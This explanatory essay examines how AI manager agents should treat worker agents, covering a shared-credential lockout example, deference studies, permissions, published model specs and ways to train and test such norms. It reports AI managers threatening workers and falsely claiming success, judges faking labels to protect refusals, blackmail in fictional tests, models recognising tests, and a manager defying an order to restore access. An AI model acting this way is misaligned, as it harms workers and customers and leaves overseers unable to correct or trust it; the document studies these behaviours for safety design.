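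A title can also make the agent that holds it less willing to change its mind. In *Belief in Authority*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents discuss for 12 turns which of two pieces of writing was better. One agent represented the general public, and the other had one of nine titles, including judge, supervisor and expert. The public agents usually moved towards the titled agent's view. In a second experiment, the researchers took conversations between two public agents and gave the second agent a title, changing nothing else. That agent became less likely to agree with its partner's opening opinion. The titled agents therefore prevailed partly because their titles made them stubborn while their partners stayed flexible.

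Titles based on formal office, such as judge or foreman, generally had less influence than those based on expertise or personal respect. For GPT-4o on one set of examples, agreement with the titled agent rose by about 2 points for formal office and about 8 for the other titles. A neutral opinion had no such effect. The questions had no correct answer, so the experiments cannot show whether deference led to worse decisions. Choi and colleagues also tested only GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, which newer models have since surpassed.

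Deference weakens the evidence a manager gets from its workers. Suppose the manager in the shared-credential example is 85% sure of misuse, tells a worker so and asks whether it agrees. Agreement from an equally accurate, independent worker would be enough to justify a lock. But if the worker automatically agrees half the time, its agreement raises the probability only to 90%, just short of the 92% needed. A manager that doesn't allow for deference will treat the agreement as confirmation and lock anyway. It could get better evidence by first asking the worker what it saw, and only then revealing its suspicion.

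Asking each worker separately would also help bring out facts that nobody volunteers. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong one, while each agent held private facts that pointed to the right one. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of other Claude models. A single agent that had all the facts was almost always right. A manager that collects every worker's facts before deciding could therefore do much better than an open discussion, provided it doesn't announce its own view first.

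Workers are a weak check on the manager, so the manager has to examine its own instructions more carefully than it would if they readily objected. Supporters of an asymmetric standard can argue that authority therefore brings extra duties. Supporters of a uniform standard would reply that any agent others defer to has this duty, and the influence of the expert title in Choi and colleagues' experiments favours that reply. However, Vaid's workers ignored a teammate's endorsement but copied cheats that the system had accepted, which suggests that the power to approve work creates some of the deference.

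A firm could also train its workers to resist bad orders. GPT-5's response to a simple instruction suggests this may be fairly easy when the request is plainly unsafe. It is harder when the order is merely mistaken, because the worker often knows less than the manager. A worker that demands proof of every order may also keep using a stolen key after the manager has correctly told it to stop.

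## What a stricter standard would say, act by act

An instruction to "take more care when in charge" is too vague for a model to follow or a reviewer to check. The table gives one way to make it more specific for each of seven things a manager does. The ordinary norms apply to every agent, including managers.

| Act | Ordinary norm for any agent | What a manager must add | Whom the addition mainly protects |
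|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning work | Describe the task truthfully, and ask for nothing you may not do yourself | Pass on the principal's limits and any order to stop, and give the worker the facts it needs | The principal and third parties |
| Granting access | Share no credential without permission | Give the least access that will do the job, for a set time | People whose data the access opens |
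| Refusing a request | Refuse openly | Give a reason the worker can act on, and say who else can decide | The worker's customer |
| Judging output | Give an honest opinion | Check the facts, use the same criteria for every worker, and hand over the decision if you have a stake in it | Everyone who relies on the record |
| Sanctioning | Report a problem, but leave penalties to others | Hear the worker's account first unless delay would do harm, and do only what prevents the harm | The worker's customer, and the worker if it has interests |
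| Ending a run | Stop only your own work | Pause first, save the work and arrange for someone to finish it | A customer in the middle of a job |
| Reporting upward | Be honest about your own work | Include workers' objections, evidence against your view and your own mistakes | The principal |

Each addition can backfire. A manager that tries to give workers the facts they need may give them everything it has. For example, it may send a customer's payment history to a worker that only needs to translate the customer's complaint letter.

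Very narrow access leads to constant requests for more. OpenAI warns in its *Model Spec* that people who must confirm trivial actions may get used to confirming everything. A sensible grant of access covers one whole job, so the worker has to ask again only when the job changes.

Explaining a refusal can show a dishonest or hijacked worker how to get around a control. If the manager explains that payments above $10,000 need approval, the worker can send two payments of $6,000. If managers had to explain only refusals, approving would also be easier than refusing, which could make an indulgent manager like Seymour Cash even more lenient. Expensive approvals should therefore need a written reason too.

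A manager that judges only what it can verify will miss some bad work. For example, a sales report can have every figure correct but omit that half the customers have since cancelled. The manager should be free to comment on anything, but should point to a specific fault or omission before rejecting the work.

Punishing an AI worker has less purpose than punishing a person. A worker whose run has ended takes nothing it learned into its next job, unless someone keeps the record or uses it for training. The manager should therefore cut a worker's budget to stop waste, not to make an example of it. The manager may still warn a worker that it will reassign the job at noon, if it has the power to do so and intends to. The duty to hear the worker first is risky because a hijacked worker can use the time to copy more data or erase its traces.

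Pausing a worker is gentler than ending its run, but a paused worker may still have access to systems. Each forgotten worker with live credentials gives an attacker another way in, so a pause should suspend access as well.

Full reports can overwhelm the person who receives them. The manager could immediately report lost service, irreversible acts and its own mistakes, and log the rest. It would then choose what counts as urgent, so workers also need a way to reach a person directly.

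### The shared credential, step by step

In the shared-credential example, the manager should first make any check that takes only seconds, such as looking up which machine sent the suspicious requests. It can also ask each worker what it has been doing, without revealing its suspicion.

Next, it should look for the narrowest act that would stop the harm. On the earlier figures, a wrongful lock costs 12, and stopping a real theft is worth 13 compared with leaving the key alone. Suppose the manager can instead block bulk downloads. This would prevent 80% of the damage from a theft, for a gain of 10.4, and a wrongful block would cost only 3. Blocking downloads is better than doing nothing when

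*p* > 3 / (3 + 10.4) ≈ 0.22

The full lock is better than the block only when

13*p* − 12(1 − *p*) > 10.4*p* − 3(1 − *p*)

which means that *p* must be above about 0.78. Without the narrower option, the manager would lock the whole key at 0.48. With it, the manager can act on weaker evidence but needs stronger evidence to stop everyone's work.

When the manager acts, it should record what it saw, how likely it thinks misuse is and which milder steps it rejected. Its notice to the workers can be shorter: "I have blocked bulk downloads on the shared key until 15:10 while a person reviews some unusual requests. I have not concluded that any worker did anything wrong." The manager should also tell the workers how to reply, but not which pattern made the requests look suspicious, because a thief may control one of the workers.

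The four customers need to know that some work will be late and when to expect it, but they do not need to hear about a theft that may not have happened. A person should send the notice of the delay unless the firm has authorised the manager to write to customers. The manager should report its suspicion to the firm at once and include any evidence against it, such as a large job that one worker began just before the requests started.

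The block should last an hour. The manager should be able to renew it once, on fresh evidence, while trying to reach someone else. Otherwise a thief could get the key back because nobody at the firm answered the phone. The access system should time the block, because the manager may not be running when the hour is up. Under the *Model Spec*, every agent has a shutdown timer and must stop acting when it runs out, until someone confirms a new scope, so a manager whose timer ran out during the block could not lift the block.

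If the suspicion proves wrong, the manager should restore access, restart the interrupted jobs, remove any mark against a worker and send a correction to everyone who received the first notice. Corrections do not always work, as Vaid's experiment with reversed approvals showed, so it would be better to keep unproven suspicions out of the permanent record. If the suspicion proves right, the firm should give each worker its own key.

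Most of this conduct is required regardless of rank. OpenAI tells every model to prefer reversible actions, document them and limit disruption to the user and other people. A worker about to take the firm's database offline would have to do the same. The stricter standard also requires giving the workers a hearing and an explanation, and correcting their records. The database update involves no accusation, so it does not require these steps.

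### What the published documents require

OpenAI added its rules for agents to the *Model Spec* in September 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list several later updates, the most recent in August 2026, but describe no changes concerning subagents.

Under these rules, OpenAI classes creating subagents as a high-risk activity, alongside hacking, deception and acquiring resources. A model may create subagents only if its instructions explicitly authorise it. Delegating work and widening permissions count as side effects, which the model should minimise. A model that delegates must ensure that its subagents, and any agents they create, work within the same scope and obey later changes, including requests to stop.

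The scope records what the user has agreed to, such as the allowed tools, the latest finishing time and the maximum cost. "The same scope" could allow too much if a model took it literally. Suppose the user allows $100, and the manager creates three workers that each create three more. If each of the 13 agents has its own $100 limit, together they can spend $1,300. The manager has to divide the $100 among them instead. It should also give each worker only the tools it needs, in line with OpenAI's general advice to keep access to a minimum.

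OpenAI is therefore strict about when a model may become a manager and about keeping the whole team within the user's wishes. Its sections on autonomy and side effects do not state how much evidence a manager needs before stopping a worker, whether it must give the worker a reason, or how it should judge the work. The guidance on side effects comes closest to answering these questions. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as a rubric, a list of considerations the model must balance against finishing quickly and well. Developers cannot switch this guidance off, but two careful models could balance the same considerations differently.

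Some of the general advice suits a worker better than a manager. Under the *Model Spec*, a model should default to inaction when two of the highest-level rules conflict. Claude's constitution, which guides the training of Anthropic's models, similarly favours "raising concerns, seeking clarification, or declining to proceed" over acting on assumptions, according to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*. A worker that stops and asks usually does little harm, but a manager that does so may let a theft continue. A standard for managers would have to specify when waiting is more dangerous than acting.

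Microsoft AI published its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* as a draft for public consultation on 14 September 2026. The code covers only the company's in-house models (Gibson, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, 2026). It is 37 pages long and centres on human control, and Microsoft intends to use it in developing models from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts for future models (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026).

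Microsoft's draft code of conduct ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Models must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. This fits the company's wider aim in Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, where Suleyman rejects unlimited, highly autonomous systems in favour of AI that stays within limits.

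Both rules would restrain a manager. It could not use its workers' need for it as a reason to refuse a shutdown. If it lacked permission to delete a customer's records, asking a worker with that permission to do it would presumably count as a workaround. But both rules concern obedience to people and do not settle how a manager should treat the agents below it. They also leave open the difficult case in which another agent orders the shutdown. A worker that obeys its manager's order to shut down is respecting human control only if a person gave the manager the power to stop workers, and not if the manager took that power for itself.

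The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Needs a Ten Commandments* proposes a single minimum moral standard for all models, in terms simple enough for a senator and a welder to agree on. This leaves room for further duties that apply only to models that manage other agents.

### What a manager owes an AI worker

OpenAI's *Model Spec* describes the assistant as "fundamentally a tool designed to empower users and developers". If that is all a worker agent is, a manager cannot wrong it, and before ending a run would need to consider only who was relying on the work. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that an earlier version of the spec implicitly assumed AIs are only tools.

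Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, observe that people still set most of an AI agent's goals while the agent works out the steps, which gives the tool view some support. They treat agency as a matter of degree and see little reason to deny some of it even to a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room. Few people think they owe a vacuum cleaner an explanation, so being an agent is probably not enough to be owed one. To decide what something is owed, philosophers more often ask whether it can have experiences, or has interests that can go better or worse.

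Nobody can yet answer that question with confidence for language models. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argue that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious or robustly agentic in the near future, and that companies should prepare for it. One way to act under this uncertainty is to compare expected harms. Let *q* be the chance that the worker has interests, *h* the harm an act would do to it if it does, and *c* the cost of avoiding the act. Restraint is worthwhile when

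*qh* > *c*

Suppose *q* is 1% and a threat would do 5 units of harm. The expected harm is 0.05 units, and the manager loses almost nothing by leaving the threat out of a message, so it should leave it out. If locking the shared key harmed each of the four workers as much, the total expected harm would be 0.2 units, which is far too little to justify leaving the key available to a probable thief.

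This calculation is weak because *q* and *h* are guesses. For some acts, nobody knows whether *h* is a harm. Ending a run might be bad for a worker, neutral, or a relief. Large numbers make the problem worse. With a million workers, the same guesses total 50,000 units, enough to outweigh almost any human interest in the decision. The argument therefore works best for restraint that requires little sacrifice, such as not making threats solely to apply pressure. Anthropic took a step of this kind in 2025, when it let some Claude models end persistently abusive conversations.

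Even if AI workers have no interests, restraint still protects the customers they serve and the accuracy of their reports. In a mixed team, the manager may not know whether "worker 3" is a program or a freelancer, and it would be wrong to threaten a freelancer. But none of these is a reason to keep a worker running once it has finished and saved its results and nobody depends on it.

### When the manager's duties and its orders conflict

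Loyalty to the firm may conflict with fairness to a worker. Suppose the firm orders the manager not to explain the lock to the workers, because one of them may be helping the thief. The manager should obey, because the explanation is a procedure that serves the firm and its customers, and the firm has a good reason to delay it. But the manager should refuse an order to invent a different explanation, or to record a failure against a worker that had done its job, because other people rely on the record.

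Between these extremes, the manager should state its objection and then comply. If the firm wants to end ten runs to save money, the manager should point out that three customers are still waiting for results. The firm may decide the saving is worth it. Under the *Model Spec*, a model may likewise push back politely but should respect the user's final decision. The firm has less discretion over human workers because the law gives them rights that the manager cannot waive.

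A more dangerous conflict arises when a model uses its own high standards as a reason to disobey. If a person at the firm orders the manager to restore the key, and the manager still thinks misuse is 60% likely, it might refuse for the customers' sake. In the experiments by Lynch and colleagues, judges similarly gave false labels to protect refusals they approved of.

OpenAI rules out much of this. A model must stay within its agreed scope even if going beyond it seems to be in the user's best interest, and it may not make itself an enforcer of laws or morality. OpenAI also says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, which it doesn't want its models to pursue autonomously.

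Developers can reduce the danger by writing the stricter norms as limits on how the manager uses its own powers. These norms could require the manager to ask, explain, object or decline a new task. They could never give it a power nobody had granted, or let it keep one its principal had withdrawn.

A stricter standard would have to define declining carefully, because a manager that declines to lift a lock leaves it in place. The manager could first verify that the order to restore the key came from the firm, since a thief would also want the key back. It could also tell the person that it thinks someone has stolen the key, but it would then have to either restore the key or hand over control so that the person can.

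Under this rule, the person will sometimes be wrong, and customers will lose data that a defiant manager would have saved. But models are often overconfident, and every copy of a defiant model might defy its principal in the same kind of case, whereas a person's mistake about one key affects one firm.

### Which limits belong in permissions

A norm works only if the model follows it, and the Council on Foreign Relations notes that agents do not always stay within the constraints their developers impose. Anthropic divides an agent into four parts: the model, the harness (instructions and guardrails), the tools, and the environment the agent runs in. A well-trained model can still do harm if the harness, tools or environment are badly set up. Users of some Anthropic products can allow an action, block it or require approval each time.

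A limit belongs in the permissions if a developer can state it in advance and software can enforce it without judging the case. The $30 limit on the boss in Borah's game is an example. The model or a person has to make decisions that depend on evidence or fairness.

| Power | Limit the developer should set | Judgement left to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Creating workers and spending | One budget and one maximum number of agents for the whole team | How to divide them |
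| Granting access | No grant wider than the manager's own, and an end date for each | How much access the job needs |
| Locking a credential | One hour, with one renewal before a person must decide | Whether the evidence justifies a lock |
| Judging work | No rating of agents whose results affect the manager's own evaluation | Whether the work is good |
| Ending runs | Automatic saving, and a person's approval before deletion | Whether to stop the worker |
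| Reporting | Logs the manager cannot edit, and a channel from each worker to a person | What the firm needs to hear first |

Permissions cannot replace good judgement. Software can stop a manager from rating an agent in which it has a stake, but it cannot make the manager's other ratings fair. Approvals also lose their value when there are too many. Anthropic found that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated prompts, so its coding tool can ask them to approve a whole plan instead. That works less well for a manager whose workers run in parallel, and Anthropic acknowledges that subagents make it harder for users to understand and steer the work. The model's own judgement about when to ask therefore still matters. Claude checks in with users about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more often.

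Permissions can also fail. Nguyen (2026), writing for the Global Association of Risk Professionals, warns that a permission meant for a simulation can become a path into a real system. A manager might then delete real accounts, thinking they are test accounts. Under the *Model Spec*, a model should act as if its side effects are real, even when it is probably in a test, unless explicitly told otherwise.

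## Training a norm that depends on position, and testing it

An asymmetric standard requires a model to recognise that it has authority over another agent and then apply the stricter norm. A manager that ends a worker's run without hearing from the worker may not have realised that the decision was its own, or it may have ignored its duty. Training in fairness will do little to fix the first failure, because the manager doesn't know what powers it has.

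### How a model could know that it is in charge

Titles are the easiest clue to position, and models respond to them even when they confer no power. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, Barkett (2026) had two copies of GPT-4.1 nano rate the sentiment of the same film reviews, see each other's ratings and then revise their own. He called one copy a "senior expert and team leader" and the other a "junior trainee". The junior moved towards its partner's rating in 59% of trials and the senior in 24%, although neither could overrule or penalise the other. When he gave the senior title to a weaker model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, the difference disappeared. Both models are small and old, so current models may rely on titles less.

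Suppose the firm with the shared credential has an agent called the "coordinator". Its instructions describe it as a timekeeper, but the permission system lets it lock the key. Another agent, called the "manager", only forwards the workers' reports and cannot assign, judge or stop anything. A model that chooses its norm by title will apply the stricter norm as the manager and the ordinary norm as the coordinator. The manager will waste a little time on needless procedure, while the coordinator may cut off four customers without asking any worker for an explanation.

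The names of software settings can mislead in the same way. In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) listed 599 outcomes that require authority, such as reading a credentials file, and worked out who could bring about each one in three coding tools. OpenCode's "Plan" and "Build" modes allow the same 537 outcomes, although "Plan" sounds more restricted. Plan blocks the ordinary file editor but leaves the agent a command line that can change the same files. Gemini CLI's Plan mode, by contrast, removes the command line and allows only 76 outcomes.

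A setting can also give an agent more power without making new outcomes possible. Codex's "Full Access" mode allows 599 outcomes, compared with 597 when the user has to approve risky actions. But the share that the agent can bring about alone rises from 53% to 100%. To capture this, Chen and colleagues give an agent a score of 1/*d* for each outcome, where *d* is the size of the smallest group that can bring it about and in which the agent is indispensable. The agent scores 0 if it cannot contribute. With user approval, Codex's agent can bring about 318 outcomes alone and 279 with the user, so its average score is

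(318 + 279/2) / 599 ≈ 0.76

With Full Access, the average is 1. Subagents that Codex's main agent creates have the same score as the main agent, so we can infer little about what they can do from their being subordinates.

These scores measure power over files, systems and credentials. A designer could measure power over other agents the same way, by listing outcomes such as "lock out worker 3" or "end worker 2's run". The agents that can bring about these outcomes on their own most need a stricter norm, whatever their titles.

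The model then needs to know the result. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) contrasts traditional software, in which access controls set precise limits, with agents that receive authority through ordinary language. An instruction to "keep the workers on track" may or may not include permission to stop one. Some versions of *SudoBench* (2026), a test of whether agents stay within their permissions, include a remedy: the software running the agent gives it a list of permitted actions at the start of the session, and no later message can change the list.

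A similar list of powers over other agents would help a manager recognise its position. It would also protect the manager from a thief who writes "you are only an adviser here" to make it less careful. But the list would have to name outcomes rather than tools. Telling OpenCode's planning agent that it cannot use the file editor would be accurate, but the agent might wrongly conclude that it cannot change files.

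### The price of missing authority, and of seeing it everywhere

Developers could avoid the problem of recognition by training the model to follow the strict norm in every position, but it would then often be stricter than necessary. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 decisions involve authority over another agent, and that the model correctly detects its authority in 90% of those 200 but wrongly detects it in 10% of the other 800.

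| Rule | Authority cases left unguarded | Needlessly strict decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Strict norm only with authority | 20 | 80 |
| Strict norm everywhere | 0 | 800 |
| Ordinary norm everywhere | 200 | 0 |

Let *U* be the average net cost of failing to apply the strict norm in a case that calls for it, and *S* the cost of one needlessly strict decision. The asymmetric rule is cheaper than strictness everywhere when

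20*U* + 80*S* < 800*S*

so an unguarded case must cost less than 36 needlessly strict ones. The asymmetric rule is also cheaper than the ordinary norm everywhere if *U* is more than about 0.44*S*. It therefore wins over a wide range of costs, but the upper limit depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Unguarded | Needlessly strict | Asymmetric rule beats strictness everywhere if *U*/*S* is below |
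|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 80 | 36 |
| The model recognises 99% of authority cases | 2 | 80 | 360 |
| It recognises only 50% | 100 | 80 | 7.2 |
| It wrongly flags half the other cases | 20 | 400 | 20 |
| 800 of the 1,000 decisions involve authority | 80 | 20 | 2.25 |

The last row suggests that a company building a model mainly to manage other agents should probably train the strict norm everywhere. The asymmetric rule makes more sense for a general-purpose model that is only occasionally in charge.

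Suppose one unguarded decision in ten leads to a wrongful lock that a hearing would have prevented. With the earlier loss of 12 for a wrongful lock, *U* is 1.2. If the loss from a needless hearing is 0.05, the ratio is 24 and the asymmetric rule is better. If that loss is 0.03, the ratio is 40 and the model should hold a hearing every time. Less burdensome duties are even better candidates for training everywhere. A written note of the reasons might prevent only a tenth as much harm, but with a loss of 0.001 its ratio is 120. Developers could therefore train every agent to write down its reasons, but train only agents with authority to hold hearings.

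The calculation assumes that the model's mistakes about its position are no more common in cases where they do more harm. This is optimistic, because the model is most likely to miss powers that its instructions do not mention, and those may also be the powers that nobody supervises. If half the missed cases do ten times as much harm as a typical one, the limit of 36 falls to about 6.5.

The calculation also assumes that the model applies the strict norm whenever it thinks it should. If it did so only 80% of the time under both rules, the limit would still be 36, because the savings and the losses would shrink by the same proportion. But a model may come to follow a norm more reliably if it practises it in every decision than if it uses it only occasionally. If the model followed the norm 95% of the time under the uniform rule and 80% under the asymmetric one, the limit would fall to about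 15.

A supporter of the uniform standard would object that it requires extra care only when the stakes are high. That rule has its own recognition problem, because the model must notice the stakes, and small models in experiments by Yamin and colleagues often failed to notice when they lacked information about costs. A model can probably read a list of its powers more easily than it can judge the consequences of an act. But the list would not prompt a worker to take care before a database update that cuts off the same customers.

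A developer could use both triggers. Suppose the model also notices high stakes in 70% of the authority cases and wrongly sees them in 10% of the others. If the two triggers' mistakes are independent, unguarded authority cases fall from 20 to 6 and needlessly strict decisions rise from 80 to 152. The second trigger is worth adding if an unguarded case does more harm than about five needlessly strict decisions.

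### Instructions and an honest way to fail

The easiest way to teach a norm is to write it in the prompt. In Manager Coercion Bench, an instruction not to coerce ended the existential threats. A model could follow that instruction without recognizing that it had authority, because the same sentence can apply to peers and managers.

That result does not show that an instruction can replace training. The instruction named the behaviour the researchers were measuring, so a manager could obey it and still quietly halve a worker's budget or falsely rate the worker as bad. The firm also has to remember to include the instruction, and a manager that writes its subagents' prompts has to pass it on.

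Explicit rules do have an advantage for managers. OpenAI argues that they help when a model sees only the current interaction and rarely knows what safeguards exist outside it. A manager about to lock the key may not know whether a person will review the decision within minutes or never. With a rule such as "assume that nobody will review a lockout unless your instructions name the reviewer", the manager would not have to guess.

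Changing the available options can work as well as changing the instructions. In Manager Coercion Bench, giving the models an honest way to report failure nearly ended their false reports of success. Grok stopped lying, and Gemini lied in only one of 30 conversations. This option removed a reason to deceive the firm, but the models continued to threaten the worker.

A firm should give its managers similar options, such as marking work "unable to verify" instead of accepting or rejecting it. Using these options must also carry little penalty, because a manager has a reason to hide failures again if the firm counts every unverified report against it. In the judging experiments by Lynch and colleagues, some Claude models gave false verdicts even when they could decline, so the option to decline cannot remove every motive for a false report.

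### Training by example

Developers can also try to teach an asymmetric standard by training a model on examples of good conduct in each role, but the examples may not show the model which feature of the situation matters. If the careful agent in every example is called "manager" and can also shut workers down, the model could learn to be careful when it has the title, when it has the power, or only when it has both.

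Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this kind of ambiguity in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained two copies of a small model on the same conversations, which expressed cheese preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Beforehand, they had trained one copy on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. The first copy then preferred cheaper items in areas such as art and transport, while the second took more pro-American political positions.

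Training examples for managers should therefore include cases where an agent's title doesn't match its power. A "coordinator" that can lock the key should hold a hearing, while a "manager" with no powers should get on with its work. The examples should also show agents without authority behaving well, so that the model doesn't learn that only managers have to be honest and careful.

An agent's name may matter as well as its title. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers think the model partly dropped the character it had learned in safety training. Firms often give manager agents their own names, as Anthropic did with Seymour Cash, so examples should cover a variety of names.

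### Training on reasons

Kutasov and colleagues used fictional tests in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime to achieve its goals. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted similar temptations, but its average rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When the transcripts also included the assistant's reasoning about its values and ethics, the rate fell to about 3%. The assistant acted acceptably in both sets of transcripts, so the reasoning seems to have made much of the difference.

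Another set of examples was even less similar to the test. In these conversations, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice without taking any action itself. Three million tokens (words or parts of words) of this advice reduced misconduct to roughly 1%, about as much as 85 million tokens of examples resembling the test. The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice, since misconduct was 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution.

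Training on documents about Claude's constitution, together with stories about AIs behaving well, also helped, reducing blackmail from 65% to 19% in another set of experiments. When the researchers continued some of these runs with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, the benefit persisted.

A developer could adapt the advice method to managers. A user might ask whether to suspend a contractor based on one anonymous complaint, and the assistant would explain why the contractor should have a chance to reply. The model would learn the reason for a hearing without being put in charge of anyone. Whether it would then give its own workers a hearing is untested, because Kutasov and colleagues did not try to teach a norm that changes with position.

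Explaining a rule can also make a model less likely to twist it. Li and colleagues taught models five rules in three forms: bare, with explanations, or with many detailed subrules. The models sometimes reinterpreted the rules to justify harmful acts. One model did this in 20% of cases with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. In a newer model, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%. A manager might similarly treat its duty to protect customers as permission to keep a key locked after its principal has ordered it to restore access. Explaining that the duty limits its powers and never adds to them may reduce that risk.

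### Why the lesson may not carry over

Success on one test can give a false impression of what a model has learned. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on situations resembling their test reduced misconduct on that test but did not improve results on separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those in that training.

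Training on documents about good AIs has also produced disappointing results. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports training a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about fictional AIs that behaved well. The model gave better answers to questions resembling the documents, but on more realistic tests in which it acted as an agent, it did no better on average than a model not trained on them. In some tests, a model trained on documents about AIs behaving badly behaved better than the one trained on documents about good AIs.

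The two companies' results do not directly contradict each other, because OpenAI used different documents and deliberately left out safety training afterwards, while Kutasov and colleagues generally combined documents with other training. Still, in December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) cautioned in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

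Poor generalisation is a particular problem for an asymmetric standard. A model that learned to hold hearings as the manager of a software team might not hold them as the "coordinator" of hospital appointments, even if it had the same powers. In the cost comparison, this would lower the 90% recognition rate or make the model apply the norm less often. The uniform rule can also generalise poorly, but its training examples can come from every position, so a new situation is more likely to resemble one of them. Developers who prefer the asymmetric standard would need to train on examples from many kinds of work and measure how well the model recognises its authority in kinds left out of training.

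### Separating the title from the power

A sound test gives the same model the same task as a peer, a manager and a subordinate, and pairs each title both with and without the power to lock the key. Suppose the model rates an identical report from a worker in every version, and two of the titles produce these rates of unfair ratings:

| Title | Cannot lock the key | Can lock the key |
|---|---|---|
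| Peer | 10% | 14% |
| Manager | 18% | 30% |

The full table shows that the manager title alone adds 8 percentage points and power alone adds 4. Having both adds a further 8, which makes a gap of 20 points between a powerless peer and a powerful manager. A researcher who compared only those two conditions would find the gap but could not explain it. Fixing only the permissions or only the title would leave the effect of the other in place.

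Researchers need the subordinate version to detect a side effect of asymmetric training. If a model becomes fairer as a manager but starts hiding its mistakes as a worker, it has learned that high standards apply only to those in charge. Researchers should compare its conduct as a worker before and after training.

Changing only an agent's power is difficult. Agachan and colleagues came close by keeping the workers' prompts, tools and data the same in both kinds of report-writing team. But the prompts for managers that could send work back also called their authority "absolute", while the prompts for the other managers stressed that they had none. The managers with this power also reviewed everything the team had written, while the others saw only the latest piece. A cleaner test would use one neutral prompt and change only the list of permissions.

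The workers' behaviour needs to be the same too, because a live worker may respond differently to a manager than to a peer. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) solves this by writing the subordinates' material in advance. It changes that material between two versions of a task and measures the effect on the senior agent's final decision or report. In the shared-credential example, the logs in only one version could show that a worker had just begun a large, legitimate job, and a careful manager should be less suspicious in that version. But a scripted worker cannot answer unexpected questions, so testing whether the manager gives a fair hearing still requires a live worker.

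To find out which step of the asymmetric standard failed, a researcher could ask a separate copy of the model to list the agents it can cut off. The copy should be separate because answering the question could remind the original model of its duties. A wrong list suggests that the model failed to recognize which agents it has authority over. If the list is right but the model still skips the hearing, it has failed to apply the norm.

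### Scoring leniency and checking for test awareness

A test that counts only threats and unfair penalties will favour a manager that approves everything. Suppose two managers each review 50 honest pieces of work and 50 that contain a cheat. The first wrongly rejects 2 honest pieces and approves 30 cheats, while the second wrongly rejects 5 honest pieces and approves 5 cheats. The first looks better on harshness alone, but it makes 32 mistakes to the second's 10. A researcher should report both kinds of mistake and weight them by the harm they do.

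The test should also score separately whether an agent stays within its powers. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* measures whether agents exceed their permission, even if no harm follows. A manager that locks a key without permission and happens to catch a thief should fail that part of the test.

Good results mean little if the model behaves well only because it recognises the test. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on research strategy, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's tests of misaligned behaviour, but the model had also become much better at recognising when it was being tested. When researchers compare positions, one may also look more like a test than another, as the manager's apparently did to DeepSeek in Manager Coercion Bench. Researchers therefore need to measure test awareness for each combination of title and power, not just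 for the test as a whole.

Reading a model's reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to tell whether it recognises a test. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Researchers can also look for signs of test awareness in the model's internal activity, or make the tests harder to recognise. In January 2026, Anthropic added measures to Petri 2.0, its automated auditing tool, to make test scenarios more realistic.

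Tests can also use real records. For one of its deception tests, OpenAI has a model write the next reply in ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. A firm could do the same with its manager agents' records, stopping each one just before a lockout or a rejection and letting the new model decide. It could then change the title or the list of powers and rerun the same moment. The records would have to include ordinary approvals as well as disputes, or the firm would learn nothing about leniency.

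The firm should repeat the test whenever it changes the manager's permissions, because a manager that behaved well when a person had to approve every lock may behave differently when it can lock the key alone.
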